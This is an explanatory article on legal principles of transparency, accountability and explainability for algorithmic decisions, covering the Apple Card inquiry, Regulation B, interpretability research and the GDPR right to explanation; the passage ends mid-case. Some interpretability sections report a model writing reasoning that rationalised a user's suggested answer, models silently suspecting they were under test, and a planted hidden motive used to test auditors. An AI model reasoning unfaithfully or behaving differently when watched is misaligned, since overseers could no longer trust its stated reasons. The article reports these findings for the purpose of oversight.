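# Transparency, accountability and explainability as principles for regulating algorithms and deep learning

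## What do transparency, accountability and explainability mean in law?

Transparency, accountability and explainability are principles that lawmakers apply when an organisation uses a computer system to make or shape decisions about people. These systems range from short scorecards, which add up points for a few facts about a person, to deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations using numerical weights learned from examples. Much of the legal vocabulary predates both kinds of system. Rules on lending, welfare and public administration required reasons and hearings before machine learning was common, and legislators have applied those requirements to the new systems.

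Suppose a woman applies for a credit card and the bank, relying on a scoring system, turns her down. She will want to know which facts counted against her, whether they were correct, what she could change and whom she could ask to review the decision. A regulator has less interest in her file and needs to know whether, across all the bank's applicants, women fare worse than men with the same credit history, and whether anyone at the bank checked. Members of the public who have never applied for the card would want to know whether banks use such systems, what data go into them and whether the law governing them is adequate.

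The dispute behind the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) shows how far these interests can diverge. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not tell him why. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and the bank did so every time, citing factors such as income, indebtedness and missed payments. The bank had given these explanations to the regulator but not to its customers. Federal law required lenders to give applicants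 reasons only for a refusal, so the bank did not have to explain credit limits to customers who disliked them.

Transparency means making information about a system, its data, its use or its maker available to the public, a regulator or an affected person. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain why a system gave an output in terms people can use. Accountability means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum (a court, regulator, legislature or public) that can judge the conduct and impose consequences. Each can exist without the others, although people who write about AI often treat the words as near-synonyms.

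A city that publishes the complete code of the system it uses to select households for fraud checks is being transparent, but it may still not explain why the system selects them. Krafft, Zweig and König point out in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* that a learning system consists of two algorithms. One infers decision rules from data, and the other, usually fairly simple, applies those rules to new cases. The code shows how the system learns and applies rules, but what it learned also depends on the data. For this reason, Larsson and Heintz (2020) think in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* that a reviewer is very unlikely to find the source of an unfair outcome by reading code.

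A firm can also explain its decisions without being accountable for them. Suppose a platform ranks freelance workers and tells each of them, accurately and in plain words, which late deliveries lowered their rank. The platform is still not accountable for the ranking if no court, regulator or contract term lets a worker dispute it. A good explanation of one decision also does not show that the system's builders took due care. Krafft and colleagues observe that biases may be invisible to any single person, and that showing what the builders did about them requires a different kind of disclosure.

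Conversely, a legislature can make operators liable for a system that nobody understands. Under strict liability, an injured person need not prove that the defendant was at fault or intended harm. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of case studies in law and regulation, gives the example of a company that needlessly stores explosives near pedestrians. If the same rule applied to an opaque system, its operator would have to pay for the damage it caused even if no engineer could explain why it acted that way.

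### Accountability as a relation

Whether strict liability amounts to accountability in the full sense depends on how accountability is defined. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed an influential definition while writing about European Union institutions rather than computers. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the term had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly, so that an observer could check it against the facts.

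Bovens's definition of accountability starts with an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which must be a specific person or body rather than the world at large. The actor is obliged to come forward, either formally, as when a supervisor demands records, or informally, as when an official feels bound to face the press. The actor tells the forum about its conduct and, especially after a failure, explains and justifies it. The forum can question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and it then passes judgment. The actor may face consequences, from fines to a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because this possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Another body may impose them, as when an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency reports to a parliament that can.

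The Apple Card inquiry fits the model closely. Goldman Sachs was the actor and the department was the forum. The bank handed over records and written answers, and the department questioned its representatives. The department then judged that the bank had not discriminated unlawfully but had served its customers poorly and told them too little. If it had found unlawful discrimination, it could have enforced fair lending law. The bank had already faced an informal consequence when, within days of the first complaints, it dropped a rule that made cardholders wait six months before appealing against their credit terms.

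Under this definition, transparency is at most a precondition for accountability. Bovens regards freedom of information as very important because it can supply forums with material, but publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. He also excludes public consultation, because it gathers views before a policy is made, whereas accountability looks back at what the actor did. Strict liability fits the definition only weakly. The court is a forum and damages are a consequence, but the defendant's justification, which Bovens treats as central to accountability, makes little difference to the result.

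Two problems he describes matter a good deal for automated decisions. The first, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that an organisation faces several forums at once, each with its own criteria. A court asks whether a decision was lawful, an auditor whether the money was well spent, and a professional body whether its member met the standards of the trade. The second, the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a unit, make the person at the top answer for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or work out each individual's share of responsibility. With an automated system, the people involved often work for different companies. Apple advertised its card as the creation of Apple and "not a bank", while Goldman Sachs set the credit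 policy and made the underwriting decisions, using reports from a separate credit bureau.

The political scientist Staffan Lindberg objects that defining accountability as a "social relation" between actor and forum blurs the line between accountability and other limits on an actor's freedom. He counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of the term in the literature. The definition also may not fit many automated decisions, because Bovens had public bodies in mind and many of these decisions come from private firms. Still, his conditions help identify arrangements that only resemble accountability. *Five policy uses*, drawing on work by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, notes that when only developers use explanation tools, the same company produces the information, evaluates it and decides what to do about it, which makes it both actor and forum.

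### Transparency of what, and to whom

A demand for transparency is incomplete unless it says what should be transparent and to whom. Larsson and Heintz cite a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists six things needing attention besides the algorithm: data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

The woman refused credit first needs to know that the system exists, since she cannot contest a score she does not know about. Information about the data lets her find a debt that belongs to somebody else. Code is useful mainly to specialists, who can test whether a program follows the rules its operator has announced. Performance means how often the system errs and for which groups, and only someone who holds the results for many people can see it. No applicant could have run the New York department's analysis herself. An operator can disclose all of this without disclosing anything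 about the individual decision.

A law can restrict disclosure as much by limiting who sees the information as by limiting what must be disclosed. Under a 2021 Colorado statute, insurers must tell the state's insurance commissioner how they use outside consumer data in predictive models, and the commissioner must keep this information from the public. By contrast, a 2019 Idaho statute covers tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date if released before trial, and it requires the records used to build those tools to be open to anyone who wants to inspect or test them.

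An explanation can cover a whole system or a single decision. An explanation of a system describes its purpose, the kinds of information it uses and how it generally weighs them. Illinois, for example, requires employers who use AI to assess video interviews to explain before the interview how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires explanations of individual decisions. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, and a description of its general policies is not enough.

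The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to find those reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she scored 20 points for length of employment, where the average was 35, and 40 for income, where the average was 42. The gaps are 15 and 2, so length of employment is the principal reason. This calculation is easy with a scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor, but a deep neural network combines its inputs without scoring each one separately.

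An explanation of how a system works in general cannot replace an explanation of an individual decision, or vice versa. An applicant who knows that a bank considers income, debts and payment history still does not know which of these led the bank to refuse her. Even a thousand accurate letters explaining individual refusals may not reveal that the system as a whole disadvantages people from one district.

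### How the principles entered policy

Law professor Danielle Keats Citron described much of the problem in 2008, when the systems at issue were mostly programs that applied written rules. American administrative law had long distinguished between deciding an individual's case, which requires notice and a chance to be heard, and making a general rule, which requires an opportunity for the public to take part. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron argued that automated systems do both at once without the safeguards of either. Programmers changed the substance of rules when they turned them into code, and so made policy that officials had not adopted and the public could not see. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right.

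She also explained why courts were unlikely to fix this problem one case at a time. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, judges weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Deciphering a computer system is expensive at the outset, while the benefit is many small corrections spread over many people. The cost therefore looks excessive in any one hearing, even if the same flaw has harmed thousands. Citron wanted quality control of the system itself to replace part of what adversarial hearings used to do.

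Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on scores that misdescribe them. Larsson and Heintz credit Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) with popularising the image of the black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden or beyond their understanding. Pasquale was concerned with secrecy that the law protects, such as when a company treats its code and data as property. He called for "qualitative transparency", which Larsson reads as a call for supervisory authorities to develop their own methods of oversight.

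Statements of principle then multiplied. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Transparency was the most common principle and appeared in 73, ahead of justice and fairness in 68 and responsibility in 60. The researchers counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, so a document would count whether it covered only understandable outputs or only published code. The ranking depends on the sample. Thilo Hagendorff's review of 21 documents, summarised in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), found accountability in 77% and transparency in 68%.

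The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed endorsed transparency but disagreed about what it required. Depending on the guideline, developers were expected to disclose source code, uses of data, limitations, the party responsible, or even investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while private companies mostly favoured technical solutions. The guidelines were even less clear about accountability, which they rarely defined, and they differed on whether developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry" should be accountable. Few such guidelines had legal force. Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents and found binding rules in only 4.5%, and in under a fifth of the documents that governments had issued.

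### Five uses in law and policy

Where legislators and regulators acted, they used transparency and explanation for quite different purposes. *Five policy uses* sorts these purposes into five kinds, each with a case study.

The most exact legal meaning is a duty to give a particular kind of explanation, as in Regulation B. Congress intended this duty to let consumers correct errors or improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons.

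Explanation can also serve internal management under non-binding guidance. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator issued SR 11-7, which advises banks to organise "effective challenge" to their models by staff who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get changes made. An explanation technique that is too unreliable to prove compliance with a strict rule can still be useful here as one piece of evidence among several.

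In closely regulated industries, governance rules can make explanation part of compliance. Colorado's insurance regulator, which oversees hundreds of companies with a small staff, probably lacked the capacity to judge technical explanations itself. Its early proposals relied on documentation and on testing outcomes for racial disparities. Insurers could use explanation tools in-house to meet both demands.

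A fourth use is to support lawsuits. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about an AI system and, in certain cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Idaho's statute on pretrial tools illustrates the last use, broad disclosure of models and data. The original bill would also have banned any tool that was not "free from bias". Witnesses asked who would decide that and who would pay for the assessment, and a computer scientist told the committee that definitions of fairness conflict. After the sponsor's colleagues cut the bill down to its transparency provisions, it passed almost unanimously. Legislators disagreed about whether there was a problem, but they were willing to let others look for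 one. The statute did not require anybody to explain how a tool worked, and three and a half years later it was hard to say what difference it had made, according to the case study.

### Why demand an explanation at all

These uses reflect different reasons for demanding transparency, accountability or explainability, and the reason determines what would satisfy the demand. *Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) divides the concerns behind calls for regulation into instrumental, dignitary and justificatory ones. The instrumental concern is with consequences such as error and bias. Kaminski considers it the dominant one, and technical requirements, audits and oversight boards can largely address it. The dignitary concern is that an organisation should treat people as autonomous persons and not merely process them. The justificatory concern is with legitimacy, meaning whether a decision rests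 on the kind of reasoning that ought to decide it. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the last two. Binns (2017) explains legitimacy through the democratic ideal of public reason, which requires those who exercise power over others to justify it by principles that people with differing outlooks could all accept.

Another reason for transparency is public oversight, which involves giving information to people other than the affected person. The sponsor of the Idaho bill wanted defence lawyers, researchers and watchdog groups to be able to expose faulty tools, whether or not any defendant read the files.

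The Apple Card dispute looks different under each of these views. If error and discrimination are the only concern, the department's statistical analysis did more for applicants than individual letters could have, and its published report gave the public a basis for judging the bank. On the dignitary view, the women with lower limits still had a grievance after the statistics cleared the bank, because it had set their terms and would not say why. The department also found that some spouses received different terms because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Someone concerned with legitimacy would reasonably ask whether a lender should count that against the other spouse, a question that neither the statistics nor the letters could settle.

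## Why is a deep neural network hard to explain?

Even if the owner of a neural network discloses every number in it, readers won't find a list of points like the one in a scorecard. A network small enough to work through by hand shows why.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income (x1) and debt (x2), both in units of €10,000. Its network has two intermediate units, h1 and h2, which feed into a score:

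h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 1)

score = h1 − 2·h2

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 1. "max(0, …)" means that a unit outputs its result if the result is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. An applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000 has x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. Both units output 1, so her score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the bank refuses her.

There is no single answer to how many points she lost because of her debt. In the table, her income stays at €30,000 while her debt varies.

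| Debt | h1 | h2 | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| €10,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| €20,000 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| €30,000 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
| €40,000 | 0 | 3 | −6 | −2 |

Another €10,000 of debt lowers her score by one, two or three points, depending on how much she already owes. Each extra €10,000 of income would raise her score by a point, but someone who earned €30,000 and owed €50,000 would gain nothing from another €10,000. A lender could not use the points comparison from the Regulation B commentary, because no factor has points of its own.

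Even so, anyone who knows some algebra can turn this network into a rule. An applicant who owes up to €10,000 must earn at least €10,000 more than she owes. If she owes more than that, the minimum income is €10,000 less than three times her debt, or €50,000 for a debt of €20,000.

The algebra is manageable because there are only four cases. Each of the two units is either on (passing on a positive number) or off, and each combination has its own formula for the score. Ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real network uses only some of these combinations, but still far too many to list. In a deep network, each layer also feeds the next, so whether a unit in the tenth layer is on depends on the nine layers before it.

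### How training sets the weights

In a real system, the −2 in the score formula would come from training rather than from a person's choice. A developer starts with random weights and a file of past cases with recorded outcomes, such as loans that customers repaid or defaulted on. A training program scores each case, measures how far the score is from the recorded outcome, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process.

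Suppose the file contains a customer with the same income and debt as the refused applicant, who repaid her loan, and the developer wants customers who repay to score 1. The network gives her −1, which is 2 too low, so the squared error is 4. For simplicity, this example adjusts only the two weights in the last line, 1 and −2, and keeps the weights inside h1 and h2 fixed. The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds 0.4 to both, giving 1.4 and −1.6, and the customer's score rises to −0.2. The next customer in the file may have defaulted, and adjusting for that record may lower both weights again.

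After many such steps, the weights fit the file as a whole. An engineer asked why one weight is −1.6 can only answer that this value reduced the error on past customers. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could not explain how it arrived at its strategies, including a move that Lee said no human would have played.

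The toy network is also unusual in that its units have clear meanings. One measures income left over after debt, and the other measures debt above €10,000. Training rewards accuracy and does not require units to mean anything. In large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, a single unit typically has several seemingly unrelated functions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the models representing more concepts than they have units, so that concepts must share units. Because there are billions of weights and each contributes to many different outputs, no one can point to the part of the file that contains the rule for a given decision.

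### Which kinds of opacity disclosure can cure

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. An owner may keep a system secret. The people who examine it may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may be so large and complex, and calculate in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even specialists cannot follow it.

Disclosure removes secrecy more or less by definition. It also overcomes technical illiteracy if someone with the right training reads the material for those without it. Chesterman, who divides opacity in a similar way, thinks neither problem is particularly new to the law, since courts can order a company to produce information and call experts to interpret it. But disclosure helps little with scale and complexity. An expert with all the weights of a large model can reproduce its output and still be unable to explain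 why the model produced it.

A French decree of 2017 entitles people to learn, in "intelligible form", the parameters behind an administrative body's algorithmic decision about them and the weight of each. How easily an agency could comply depends on the type of system. For a scorecard, it could list the parameters and weights on one sheet of paper. For a deep network, it could supply either the weights, which would not be intelligible, or something intelligible in their place.

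Many disputed systems are not deep networks. The benefits systems that Citron criticised in 2008 applied written rules. American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It became a standard example of a black box after a Wisconsin judge cited its scores in sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. According to Chesterman, its score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew how COMPAS had reached its scores, because the company treated the method as a trade secret. Disclosure would have let Loomis's lawyer work out how much each item had added to his score. When the owner of such a system says it cannot be explained, the obstacle is usually secrecy, and a court should not treat that secrecy as a technical impossibility.

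### Three problems that opacity causes

Chesterman argues that opacity creates three problems for regulators, each with a different remedy. One is that decisions may be *inferior*, because no one can find the errors or because a firm uses opacity to hide misconduct. Volkswagen, for instance, wrote code that made its cars appear to pollute less during official tests. Chesterman proposes more robust testing and verification for this problem. Society already accepts this approach in medicine, where a drug may be sold on the strength of clinical trials even if no one knows exactly how it works.

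Opacity can also hide *impermissible* decisions, such as those that rely on race or sex. Amazon had to shut down a system for screening job applicants after its programmers discovered that it had learned to rate women's applications lower. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in part that he had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on sex. The court also noted that, because the method was secret, it was uncertain how the program used sex. Chesterman recommends rigorous audits, and points out that auditors can rerun a program with altered settings to see whether the result changes, which they cannot do with an employer who has turned down a female applicant.

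Finally, some decisions are *illegitimate* if nobody can give reasons for them, even if they are accurate. Chesterman's main example is the courts, where judges must justify their rulings in public. Higher courts check those reasons for errors, even though, as the state's lawyer remarked in Loomis's appeal, a judge's head is a black box too. For such decisions, Chesterman thinks officials may need new forms of explanation, or should not leave the decision to a machine.

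Only the problem of legitimacy strictly requires an explanation of each individual decision. A regulator concerned with error or discrimination can learn much from outcomes, as the New York department did in the Apple Card inquiry. The extent to which a network can be explained therefore matters most in courts and public administration, where people normally expect reasons.

### What researchers can see inside large models

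Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the calculations inside a network do. Much of their recent work concerns language models. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The model's own units have mixed meanings, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the output, removed the minor features and grouped the rest by hand. The result is a diagram of a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

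One prompt was for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Alongside this two-step reasoning, there was also a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

A diagram of a substitute may misrepresent the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Another prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The diagram traced this suggestion to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features,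 the model's most likely suggestion was to ask about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the output, and it resembles what a doctor or a court would want to know. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, and whatever the substitute fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. In another medical case, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing two diagnoses or doing something else. Anthropic has said that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only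 tens of words.

Circuits may also be less distinct than the diagrams suggest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined five small open models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they identified the 10% of a model's components that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. The same large components kept recurring, but they were not specific to the task. Under one of two methods for finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to the task, but typically only about 4% of the neurons identified for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

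The disagreement between the two methods is more worrying for legal purposes. Their circuits for the same task in the same model shared only 23% of the components that either method had selected, whereas one method's circuits for two *different* tasks shared 56%. Two expert witnesses, each using one of these methods on the same system, could give a court substantially different accounts of it. The models tested were much smaller than leading commercial ones. The main experiments also did not use the kind of features that Lindsey and colleagues traced, although Li and Subramani found preliminary signs of the same problem with such features.

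AI agents may eventually reduce the labour involved. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents on explaining what each component did in 84 partly artificial circuits. Agents built on strong models usually formed sensible hypotheses but went wrong more often when testing them, and reliable validation remained the main obstacle.

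Two leading research teams have shifted away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards investigating and catching unwanted behaviour in current models.

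Not everyone has become more pessimistic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the debate over an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire. Cammarata argues that networks may follow a logic that researchers have misread. One unit in an early image-recognition model seemed to mix meanings because it responded to both cars and cats, but he now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Researchers have no agreed way to measure that share, but neither critic thinks the problem is close to solved.

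Newer tools are designed to produce readable output rather than a complete diagram. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to turn its internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A description is rated by how closely the reconstruction matches the original numbers. In one test, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive that drove dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and set an automated auditor to find the motive without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% without it, but it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The descriptions also sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them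 by other means.

### Does a model's written reasoning show what drove its answer?

Language models seem easier to explain because they can write out their reasoning in plain words. A bank or agency could keep this text and show it to anyone who asked for reasons. Its value as an explanation depends on whether it describes the calculation that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it said it had done so. The model estimated the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. They suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition through another, drawing on the many human explanations in its training data.

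The researchers then tested whether a user's suggestion could shape the model's reasoning. They gave it a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it apparently could not calculate, in a prompt where the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. Tracing showed that it had divided the user's answer by 5 to get a cosine that would fit. Suppressing the features involved moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working consistently ended at the new one. In a comparable problem that required the square root of 64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

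These are single cases in one model, and the researchers chose them with a fair idea of what they would find. They show that orderly written working can be a rationalisation, but not how often it is. Anthropic's newer tool provides some figures for a related problem, in which a model omits something relevant. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although its written output never mentioned this. On a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. The tool can be wrong, but it gave the same indication in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, so random error is unlikely to explain the higher rates in the tests.

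The problem may be growing, because a more capable model can do more of its work without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a regulator can rely on

A regulator with access to a network can rerun a disputed decision, change one input at a time and compare results across groups of applicants without understanding the network's weights. If the bank in the example used a deep network instead of two units, the regulator could still establish that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of €50,000. Turning such tests into reasons for an individual, through feature attribution or counterfactual explanations, raises other difficulties.

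Examining the inside of a network is better for showing that a protected characteristic affected a decision than for ruling it out. If researchers find features that represent the characteristic, suppress them and see the decision change, a court has good reason to conclude that the characteristic affected that decision. If they find no such features, it may still have had an effect through a part of the network they could not interpret. Because current tools often miss features that are present, a company should not be able to clear itself by searching for them and finding none.

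Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning as a claim to test. Suppose an employer's language model rejects a job application and cites lack of experience. An investigator can add five years of relevant experience and run the application again. If the model still rejects it, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If the model now accepts it, experience mattered, but the applicant's age or sex may have mattered too, and the investigator would have to vary those separately.

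Investigators can often meet a legal requirement to determine whether a particular factor changed a particular decision. But nobody can yet give a complete account of how a large network reached its output. If a law required one, operators would either replace the network with a simpler model or hand over an explanation that no one could verify.

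## What explanation does European law give a person judged by an algorithm?

Under European law, a person seriously affected by an automated decision can demand a short, plain explanation that is good enough for her to dispute the result. The law does not require a complete account of how a network reached its output. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Lawyers argued from 2016 onwards about whether the regulation contained such a right, until the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it did. Newer laws on consumer credit, AI and platform work add rights that apply under different conditions.

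### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 already contained both parts of the modern rule. One article barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person, and barred public bodies and companies from basing such a decision on a profile alone. Another article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

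The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread both ideas across the member states. Its Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 entitled them to learn the "logic involved", at least in decisions of that kind. The directive was weaker than the French law on contesting the result. A member state that allowed such decisions had to require safeguards, but letting the person give her point of view could be enough.

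The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

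Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to tell people about such automated decisions without being asked. It must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to the same information on request. Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

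### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, began the argument with a paper they circulated in 2016. They wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation", under which a person could ask why an algorithm had reached a particular decision about her. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs related to its predictions, and they expected this to be difficult for neural networks.

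Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that a company must supply the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, normally before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how its system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", they concluded that it promised the same general description and not the reasons for a particular decision.

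The drafting history supported Wachter and her colleagues. The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the safeguards in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. The researchers did not welcome this result and recommended that legislators add a right to an explanation to Article 22 if they intended people to have one.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that a person can make an access request under Article 15 at any time, including after a refusal, so the timing doesn't limit the answer to generalities. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so cleanly. If a company explains how its model treats income and debt, an applicant who knows her own income and debt learns a good deal about why it refused her. Most importantly,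 they argued that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it, and that it must at least enable her to use her other rights, such as contesting a refusal, which is hard to do without knowing the reason for it.

Wachter and her colleagues made the stronger case about what the negotiators did. But deleting a phrase from one article does not settle what different words in another mean, and their reading left people with a right to contest decisions under Article 22 but no assured means of using it.

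### When is a credit score a decision?

Even if the right existed, a company could avoid it by arguing that it had not decided anything. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued this in a case that the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency about the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which data it had used or how it weighted them. It said that these were trade secrets and that, in any case, the bank had made the decision.

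On that view, nobody owed her an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person has never invoked it.

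How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If a bank's staff often approve applicants with poor scores after reading their payslips, the bank and the agency that supplies the scores would both have a good argument that they fall outside Article 22. Applicants usually cannot tell whether their bank works this way.

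### The €10 phone contract

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that these statements did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

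CK then had a final judgment in her favour and still no explanation. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so because they thought the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She took them to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency must hand over. It appointed an expert, whose minimum list contained:

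- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as the limits of an age band

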